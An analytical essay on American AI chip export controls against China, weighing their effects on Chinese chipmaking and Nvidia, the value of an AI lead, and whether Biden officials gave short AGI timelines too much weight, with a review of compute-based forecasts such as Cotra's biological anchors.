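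Chhabra is right that China wanted independence before 2022. The ambition is older than the cases he mentions. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) begins its account with Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that Beijing announced in 2015. But a ban makes factory managers risk production on untried Chinese machines, whereas under a national plan alone they can keep buying proven American ones. Buchanan himself had warned in 2020 that controls might push China to build its own industry.

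Recent figures suggest that this has happened. Chinese machines made up about 35% of the tools installed in the country's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Sherri Wang, 2026). A Korean newspaper report, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), puts the share at only 23% of sales, perhaps because Chinese tools tend to be cheaper and simpler. It attributes the faster switch to American export controls and a worldwide tool shortage. *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu, 2026) describes a "near-frenzied" expansion of Chinese factories, which it attributes mainly to China's wish to control production where foreign supplies have become harder to get. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026)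 covers a report that reached the conclusion in the headline.

However, a rising Chinese share is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share also rises when factories simply buy fewer foreign tools. For example, a factory might plan to buy 75 foreign tools and 25 Chinese ones. If a ban stops it from buying 20 of the foreign tools and nothing replaces them, the Chinese share rises from 25% to 31%, even though Chinese companies have sold no more tools and the factory can make fewer chips.

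The kinds of machines China has learned to make matter more. CSET's Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, found that in 2025 Chinese toolmakers gained market share in machines that deposit, etch and clean thin layers of material, and in those that implant charged atoms in silicon. Lithography remained one of their weakest areas, and they lost share in all the main kinds of tools for assembling, testing and packaging finished chips. The memory maker YMTC, which the 2022 rules hit hard, now wants 70% of its tools to be Chinese, but its advanced products still depend on foreign tools, according to Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

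China's finished chips are still well behind. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor, was the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025. Lee cites an assessment by SemiAnalysis that it performed about as well as the processor in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. McGuire pointed out that AI chips are harder to make because they are much larger, so a flaw is more likely to ruin each one. If flaws spoil one phone chip in ten, the same density of flaws will spoil more than half of chips eight times the size. McGuire said that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as good as Huawei's and, going by Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times as good in two years.

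So far, the controls therefore seem to have increased China's effort but reduced its results. Schneider suggested that without them SMIC might be ahead of Intel by now. Nobody can check that, but if China had been free to buy every tool, it would have had less reason to make its own and could have made good chips much more easily. Chhabra's reply holds up fairly well for the controls on tools.

The argument is weaker for the ban on chips, which protected Chinese designers from foreign competition without taking any machines away from the factories that supply them. The ban could stay effective only if the controls on chipmaking tools were tight, and Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have liked to act faster and more aggressively on both tools and high-bandwidth memory. Schneider mentioned a chart showing that exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls began. If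 many of those machines are now making chips for Huawei, the administration shortened the period of advantage it was trying to create.

### How much did Nvidia lose?

Nvidia's sales have held up better than critics of the controls expected. According to The Wire China, its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024. China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13% only because sales elsewhere grew faster.

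By late 2026, China accounted for only a small share of Nvidia's revenue. In the last quarter before shipments stopped, sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion, which had doubled in a year. Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the forecast includes no licensed sales to China.

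If China had still accounted for 21% of Nvidia's revenue, it would have bought about $24 billion of chips in that quarter. But if Nvidia is selling everything its suppliers can make, it loses little or nothing, because it can sell those chips to somebody else. McGuire said in early 2026 that American AI companies could not get enough chips, and that AI was using so much memory that phones and televisions were becoming more expensive.

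This defence is weaker if AI progress stalls. Nvidia can do without China because the rest of the world is spending so heavily on AI. If a stall reduced that spending, Nvidia would have chips to spare and would badly need the Chinese sales. The controls are also supposed to cost the most in that case, so sales figures from a boom probably understate the loss.

Nvidia says the greater harm is strategic. Its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. The company told The Wire China that Biden's controls had "enriched Huawei" with no benefit in return. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the AI Diffusion rule at Biden's Defense Department, had a milder version of the same concern, saying tighter restrictions could create gaps in the market for Chinese companies to fill. Liza Tobin, who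 worked on China policy for both Trump and Biden, thought renewed sales would do more harm because they would give China "a bridge" from its present shortage to self-reliance.

Beijing's behaviour in 2026 supports Tobin and Chhabra. Washington approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, but by November about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The 600,000 chips have roughly four-fifths of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make this year. Beijing held them back even though Chinese companies are short of computing power, so it evidently cares a great deal about independence.

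Still, Beijing behaved this way after four years of controls. In 2022 Chinese companies were buying Nvidia's chips freely, and their government let them. American restrictions may have helped create the distrust that now makes the sales hard to restore.

The officials have shown that the loss from the controls is smaller than their critics feared, and perhaps small enough for a modest chance of powerful AI to justify the controls. They have not shown that the loss is zero, because most of it would come in the 2030s, if Chinese chipmakers with a large home market began to win customers abroad. Sales figures from 2026 cannot rule that out.

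### Does the first country to reach self-improving AI win?

The benefit in the formula depends on how much a lead is worth, and Mallaby, an early supporter of the controls, has changed his mind about that. He told McGuire on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that many people in the AI companies had backed the controls because they expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself so quickly that whoever reaches that point first wins. Two or three years earlier, the head of one major laboratory had told him that it didn't matter if the controls leaked, because America only had to slow China down for "three or four years" and then the race would be over.

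Mallaby now thinks this purest form of the timing argument is "way too simple". AI does write much of the code for new AI, he said, but a country gets little from a brilliant model until people use it. A law firm that wants to use one has to get its clients' consent, protect their data and negotiate many agreements. If such steps take years, a lead of three to six months in models may matter less than how quickly each country adopts them.

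McGuire replied that the Biden team had never tied the policy to an intelligence explosion. It wanted the largest lead it could get, whether or not anyone called the result AGI. He thought AI had already begun to speed up its own development, but he expected China to keep advancing too. The gap might widen, but not without limit, because Chinese developers can distil American models and learn more from them as those models improve.

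This view is sensible, but a less decisive lead makes the benefit, B, smaller, so powerful AI has to be more likely for the controls to be worthwhile. McGuire also said that no advantage in putting AI to use could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. By most public measures, America's lead in late 2026 was a few months. He expected it to grow, and thought that by 2027 or 2028 China might lack the computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time unless America sold it a lot of chips. If he is right, most of the benefit of the controls is still to come.

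### Did the controls cost a deal with China?

Mallaby also objected that the simple calculation leaves out the controls' effect on cooperation with China. In 2022, he argued, the administration could have worried mainly about China or mainly about the spread of dangerous AI to terrorists and rogue states. It could not easily do both, because China would hardly help America police everybody else while America was depriving it of chips. If Washington had accepted that both countries would have the technology, they might have controlled its spread together.

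McGuire said the administration had considered this and rejected it. He thought a world in which America and China managed AI jointly would be "profoundly more risky" than one with a clear American lead, which the administration believed it could get. He also doubted that Beijing would negotiate in good faith. He said Chinese officials see arms control as a tool America used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and that China was already working against the United States in cyberspace and elsewhere.

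Mallaby had just been to China, where academics and company leaders were debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions. He found the country more open to the subject than people in Washington assume. McGuire agreed that the two governments should talk, but did not think America had to supply chips first. During the Cold War, American officials quietly cooperated with Moscow on locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, because neither side wanted a stolen bomb to go off.

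The precedent shows that rivals can cooperate on narrow matters of safety, and Biden's administration did open a dialogue with China on AI risks while the controls were in force, as Sullivan mentioned to The Cognitive Revolution. But Mallaby wanted a much more ambitious agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would give countries access to AI if they agreed not to release dangerous models openly. Nobody made China such an offer in 2022, so neither man can show how it would have responded.

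If the controls did prevent a treaty on dangerous AI, believing that powerful AI is near does not make that loss easier to accept, because such a treaty is worth most when AI is powerful. Losing it reduces the benefit of the controls in the case that is supposed to justify them. In the illustrative example, if the lost treaty was worth 4, the benefit falls from 10 to 6 and the required probability rises from 9% to 14%. If the treaty was worth more than the lead, the controls were a mistake however soon powerful AI comes.

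The same is true of the risk of war. Labenz reminded Sullivan that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor after America cut off its oil. Sullivan answered that people who make this comparison also tend to say that the controls don't work, and that China believes its own claims that it will soon make better chips. He had seen no sign that Beijing had decided to fight over the controls. This is a good reply to critics who say the controls don't work, but Labenz thought they would work for several years, long enough for China to feel cornered.

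Mallaby and McGuire came closest to agreeing about open models, which developers can't withdraw once people have downloaded them. Mallaby noted that when hackers used Claude in an attack in Mexico, Anthropic could shut them out, which would have been impossible with an open model. McGuire shared the concern but drew the opposite conclusion about China. The best open models were Chinese, so he thought the first step was to hold China back. But he expected better algorithms to keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs, perhaps until one could run on a personal computer. He called that "a really scary world" and said he did not think anyone had good answers to it.

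## Did the theory lead officials to give short timelines too much weight?

Critics who say that Biden's officials gave short timelines too much weight could mean that the officials thought powerful AI was more likely to arrive within a few years than the evidence supported. They could also mean that the officials held a reasonable view but acted as if they were surer than they were, for example by putting the chance at 10% and making plans that only a 50% chance would justify. Preparing for a 10% chance is not in itself a mistake if the stakes are high enough.

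One can test the officials' beliefs by comparing them with what careful forecasters were saying at the time, and their actions by asking whether the expectation of early AGI explains what they did and what they neglected.

### How much compute is enough?

Someone can believe that compute drives AI progress without expecting AGI soon. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year from there, it reaches 10²⁶ operations in a little over four years. Turning that forecast about chips and budgets into a date for AGI requires an estimate of how many operations AGI needs, which the scaling laws do not provide.

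Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had funded CSET. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would, running in many copies, change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The human brain was the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so she estimated how much computing it had taken to "train" one. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, there is no obvious single way to count this. Cotra used six ways, which she called biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

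Her lowest estimate starts from the computing a brain does between birth and the age of 32. Her highest covers all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Three others are for training a neural network with the brain's processing power. They differ in how long the network must wait to learn whether a change made it better or worse, from a second to several years, and longer waits require more computing for each lesson. The remaining estimate assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

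| Anchor | Operations needed | Cotra's weight | Year reached if growth is 3.6-fold a year | Year reached if growth is 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2028 | 2024 |
| Neural network, short waits | 10³² | 15% | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2037 | 2029 |
| Neural network, medium waits | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2040 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long waits | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2044 | 2033 |
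| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2051 | 2037 |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. The years in the table come from a simple calculation that starts with GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes a constant growth rate in effective compute, which includes the effect of better algorithms. Both rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, which gives a yearly growth factor of 3.6 in forecasts like Cotra's and an actual factor of 10.7.

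At 3.6-fold growth, two people who accept the compute-centric theory could expect transformative AI in 2028 and 2051 respectively, while disagreeing only about how much compute it requires.

Cotra's own forecast was later than most of the dates in that column because she expected growth to slow after 2025. She assumed that spending on the largest run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Together, these imply growth of about two and a half times a year. Her model gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 47% chance by 2050, and she settled on 2050 as her median. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her median was 2040 on aggressive assumptions and 2090 on conservative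 ones. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her numbers were "very much in flux", and the report was still a draft when she discussed it on the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

The most thorough compute-based forecast available when Biden took office therefore put transformative AI about thirty years away. In an online discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter with some inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy agreed that a median of about thirty years was a fair summary of the foundation's view around 2020. This weakens the claim that the foundation, by funding CSET, brought a belief in imminent AGI into the White House.

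### Why the dates moved closer

In August 2022, two months before the chip controls, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 35% by 2036. AI had improved surprisingly fast, and she had come to think that training with short waits for feedback might be enough. She had also lowered the bar for calling an AI system transformative.

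Her colleague Tom Davidson extended the model the following year in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023). He kept Cotra's guess about how much computing AGI needs and added a feedback loop. As AI improves, it takes over part of the research on algorithms and chips, and it makes the economy richer, which pays for larger training runs. His median date was 2043, ten years earlier than the median in Cotra's model, mainly because of this loop and a higher limit on spending.

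Davidson mainly wanted to know how long the last stage would take, from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work, measured by economic value, to AI that could automate all of it. He guessed that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. Without help from AI, he expected effective compute to grow about threefold a year, so the stage would take eight years. With AI speeding up the research, his best guess fell to five years, and the median of many simulations with varied assumptions was about three.

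A person could expect AGI in the 2040s and still worry about a small lead, because a country that was behind when the last stage began would have little time to catch up.

Alexander's essay explains why Cotra's dates now look too late. Her estimates for spending and the price of computing were close, but she expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. She had based that estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other part. When the analyst John Crox put recent figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI.

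Other people had attacked the anchors themselves, which look strange. Cotra estimated the computing done by evolution by treating the average ancestor as a nematode worm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, rejected the whole method and expected some new approach to overtake it. Alexander says that no such approach has appeared and that the odd anchors made little difference, because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. He thinks a better criticism came from Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research, who said that Cotra had treated uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers and so made the forecast look more certain than it was.

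Cotra's forecast treated compute as the main bottleneck and predicted progress that was too slow because it underestimated the contribution of algorithms. An official who applied the compute-centric theory by tracking only chips would also have underestimated the pace of progress.

Progress since 2020 also gives a rough test of the lifetime anchor, the lowest one. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training run in 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations at 2020 efficiency. That is ten times what the lifetime anchor requires, but Grok 4 did not cause change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The total was still almost a thousand times smaller than the next-lowest anchor requires.

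Newer forecasts depend less on comparisons with the brain and more on trends in what AI can do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tries to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give a simple version of the forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes these engineers work at twice their normal speed, a gain of 1. He thinks the gain doubles every five months and that the milestone corresponds to 20 times normal speed, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so his estimates put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

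Kokotajlo's overall median for the automation of programmers, which also draws on other methods, is November 2027. Brendan Halstead's is January 2029 and Eli Lifland's is January 2030, though Lifland leaves a 10% chance that it will take until after October 2070. All three assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 Kokotajlo had expected the milestone in late 2029. Automating programmers is also a lower bar than AGI.

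Cotra's August 2022 update is a reasonable measure of what the evidence supported when the controls came out. A chance of about 15% for AGI by 2030 was in line with that update, so an official who then thought it more likely than not was well ahead of the evidence. No official has published the odds he would have given at the time, so nobody can show that the staff gave short timelines too much weight. By 2025 Buchanan was expecting something close to AGI within about four years and Chhabra within three. Those dates are at the early end of the range Alexander describes, from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but informed people held similar views.

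### Most forecasters expected too little

The forecasting record since then favours people who took short timelines seriously. Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

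Benjamin Todd's most striking example is mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's proposed solution to one of the Millennium problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

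Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has reason to welcome the finding that others were too cautious. But he also reports his own failed forecasts. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He thinks he was wrong partly because he saw a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, when on the curve such scores usually follow, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

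"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a different group of forecasters, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. They were also close on several other tests, including one of ordinary computer use, where they expected 60% and the best model scored 72.6%. They missed badly only on a hacking test, where AI scored 20 points higher than they expected, and hacking is probably the subject where underestimating AI matters most to a security official.

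The boldest forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August they put it at between 70% and 90%. At 75%, something the scenario expected after two years takes two years and eight months. For a government making long-term plans, that eight-month error is much smaller than the 28-year error researchers made about mathematics.

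Cotra now works at METR, a group that measures AI abilities. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January 2026 already felt "much too conservative", with ten months of the year left.

It is now hard to argue that officials overestimated how fast AI would improve. But this doesn't prove that they had good reasons for their expectations in 2022. The predictions Todd checked date from late 2024 and 2025, when forecasters had much more evidence, and officials could have been right for poor reasons.

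### A fast technology and a slow country

Critics have a better case if they accept that AI has improved very quickly and question what a country gains from being first. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that technologies such as electricity and computing shift power mainly by spreading through the whole economy. This takes decades and favors the country that uses them most widely, not, as many people assume, the one that dominates the new industry.

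In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding credits this largely to the spread of machine-based manufacturing across many American industries, which a broad supply of mechanical engineers made possible. In the 1980s Japan looked set to overtake America because of its success in electronics and memory chips. But American businesses used computers more widely, and Japan's challenge faded. On this view, a government that wants to benefit from AI should worry less about which country has the best laboratory and more about whether ordinary companies can find people who know how to use it.

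Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from the technology itself. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, productivity rose little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world as much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and at a similar pace, because there are limits to how fast hospitals, courts and armies can change. They also distrust policies that try to keep AI from people who might misuse it, and would rather make society more resilient to misuse.

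If they are right, a government that concentrates on who builds the best model this year is focusing on the wrong competition. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind American ones, but the Chinese army takes two years to put a new model into use and the American army takes three. The American army would then be using a three-year-old model, while the Chinese army would be using the equivalent of an American model two and a half years old. Buchanan, a leading believer in compute, shared the sceptics' fear that America could lead in building models but trail in using them. In his ChinaTalk interview, he also compared AI with the redesign of factories for new sources of power.

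Forecasters such as Davidson give less weight to the delays between building an AI and using it than Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor do, who think those delays largely determine how soon AI has its effects. Davidson counts a task as one AI could "readily" automate if using AI for it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. His simulations ignore most delays between building an AI and using it. He lists this as a limitation and makes a rough adjustment for it.

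The evidence so far is mixed. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. But people have adopted AI faster than forecasters predicted. They were using it for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with a forecast of 4%.

The argument about slow adoption is weakest where a small, skilled organisation can use AI without waiting for anyone else. An intelligence agency that wants to find flaws in an enemy's software needs a good model and some experts, but it doesn't need the rest of the economy to change. Buchanan's example was Big Sleep, a Google system that had found serious flaws nobody knew about. AI companies are another exception, because they have strong reasons to use their own models at once. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, slow adoption in hospitals and courts will not hold that research back.

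Even very fast progress in AI does not necessarily give one country a decisive advantage. Capabilities have risen faster than most people predicted, yet the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones. Todd's record supports officials who said AI would soon be powerful, but not the further claim that the leading country would pull away.

People who stress adoption also disagree about who is ahead. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at Biden's Pentagon, counted five AI races in a 2025 podcast, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025). In four of them, countries compete to build the best models, to use AI in their economies, to supply it to the rest of the world and to bring it into their armies and spy agencies. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which he said they should avoid. Kahl thought America led the race to build the best models, which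 people were "most obsessed with", but that nearly all the others were much closer or going China's way. Ding has argued that China is generally weaker at spreading new technology than at inventing it. If he is right, adoption matters more than the officials assumed, but America is better placed to compete on it than Kahl feared.

### What the focus on chips left undone

The Biden administration put much more effort into the chip controls than into three things that a policy based on the compute-centric theory needed in order to work. The armed forces and intelligence agencies were slow to adopt AI, the bureau that enforced the controls was short of staff and money, and the government began to address the electricity supply for data centres only near the end of Biden's term. If officials expected AGI soon, that could in principle explain the difference, because someone who thinks the race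 will be over in three years may not bother with slow reforms.

Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that America led at the AI frontier but was "behind the curve" in using AI for national security. The October 2024 memorandum ordered agencies to move faster, but it came two years after the first chip controls and three months before its drafters left office. Labenz had heard that White House staff went home to use AI research tools on their own computers, then tried to remember the results at work. Sullivan acknowledged a "disconnect" and said he had used such tools far less as national security adviser than he did afterwards.

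He blamed the government's slowness with new technology and the legal difficulty of running AI on classified systems. In the Pentagon's case, he also blamed the bureaucracy, Congress and the large defence contractors, and he worried that China's army was better placed to adopt AI quickly. Buchanan said another obstacle was that defence and intelligence officials would say they already did AI and had paid for research on it in the 1980s, without seeing how different the new models were. He added that the technology in 2023 and 2024 was not yet good enough for the reorganisation he had in mind.

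These reasons for delay are common in any large government and have nothing to do with when AGI arrives. If anything, an official who expected AGI within a few years would have wanted the agencies to practise with early versions as soon as possible. The focus on chips may have done some harm by taking up time, since the few people in the White House who cared about AI in 2021 and 2022 spent much of those two years on export controls. But ChatGPT did not yet exist, and there was little for the Pentagon to adopt.

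The administration's shortcomings in enforcing the controls are harder to excuse. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best argument against the controls, which he never heard anybody make, was that the United States government could not enforce them. He rejected that argument, but agreed that BIS was "chronically underfunded" and said he would have strengthened enforcement if he had had the power. He estimated that the administration probably hired more than a thousand people to work on AI in 2023 and 2024, but they were spread across many agencies.

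An expectation of early AGI is a very poor explanation for this gap. A government can hire and train inspectors much faster than it can build a chip factory, and smuggled chips do the most damage if the next few years are decisive. Officials who were really planning around short timelines would have made inspectors a high priority. A lack of money is a simpler explanation, because Congress sets the bureau's budget and few members champion export enforcement. The policy's designers still deserve blame for the failure, because they gave a weak agency one of the most demanding jobs in the history of export controls.

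Short timelines could be a reason either to neglect electricity supply or to prioritize it. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so someone who expects AGI in three years might ignore them. But the same person would want the largest possible training runs in those three years, and those runs need power. Sullivan wanted to "break the bottleneck on power" so that American companies would train their best models at home. Buchanan said that China was "crushing" the United States in energy production.

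In 2022 the power shortage was hard to see. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's best chips drew about 25 megawatts before cooling, which many existing grids could supply. By mid-2025 Labenz was asking Sullivan about a five-gigawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, which would draw 200 times as much. Still, people who were confident that compute would keep growing severalfold a year had better reason than anyone to expect a shortage. They seem to have applied their theory much more thoroughly to China's supply of chips than to America's supply of power.

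The Trump administration is a useful comparison because rivalry with China was evidently enough to make it care intensely about the AI race, whatever it thought about AGI. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan, told Time that most of his colleagues thought the idea of an intelligence explosion "overblown and unlikely to happen". The plan did not mention AGI. But White House insiders told the magazine that they saw losing the lead to China as the greater danger, and this belief shaped the administration's approach more than any other.

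That administration did say much more about electricity, and its plan encouraged investment in energy. Buchanan complained that it then cancelled important power projects because they were solar, which is a different kind of failure. Sullivan said in mid-2025 that the agencies were still behind in using AI, even though the officials whose beliefs might have caused the problem had left office.

### Did they act as if AGI were near?

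Much of what Biden's officials did looks like preparation for a long contest. Chhabra and Khan, two of the main believers in compute, also worked on the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidised chip factories in the United States. Buchanan gave them "tremendous credit" for that work and described the act as a supply-chain policy that had nothing to do with AGI. New factories take years to build and longer to pay for themselves, so the act was a policy for the 2030s and a poor investment for anyone who thought the outcome would be settled by 2027.

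The chip controls moved slowly for an emergency measure. The limits on high-bandwidth memory came more than two years after the first rules, and Sullivan negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese instead of coercing them. People who believed a decisive technology was three or four years away, and were willing to act on that belief, would probably have accepted more damage to alliances to move faster. Buchanan says his own view was always "maximalist", but the policy followed Sullivan, who he says had to balance other concerns.

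Even in 2025, when *AI 2027* had persuaded Labenz that an intelligence explosion might be two or three years away, Sullivan wanted the government to start with problems that were already visible. He argued that solving these would leave it better prepared for the extreme scenario "if and when it comes". This suggests that he did not give short timelines too much weight, since an official who did would presumably have started with the extreme scenario.

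The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 is much stronger evidence that officials gave short timelines too much weight. It capped the supply of advanced chips to more than 120 countries, including allies such as Poland, from 2025 to 2027. In effect, the administration gave up goodwill to keep a larger share of the world's computing power under American control for three years. That is a good trade if those years are decisive, and Sullivan was warning in the same week that they might be.

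He had another reason for limiting exports, which he later gave on The Cognitive Revolution when Labenz asked about Trump's chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He said America had long depended on the Middle East for oil and should not come to depend on it, or anywhere else, for computing power. This concern would be just as valid if AGI were thirty years away. It explains a limit on enormous data centres in the Gulf reasonably well, but it hardly explains a national quota for Poland, which was never likely to become the world's supplier of computing power. The quota makes most sense if the people behind it had come to believe that the next few years would matter far more than later ones.
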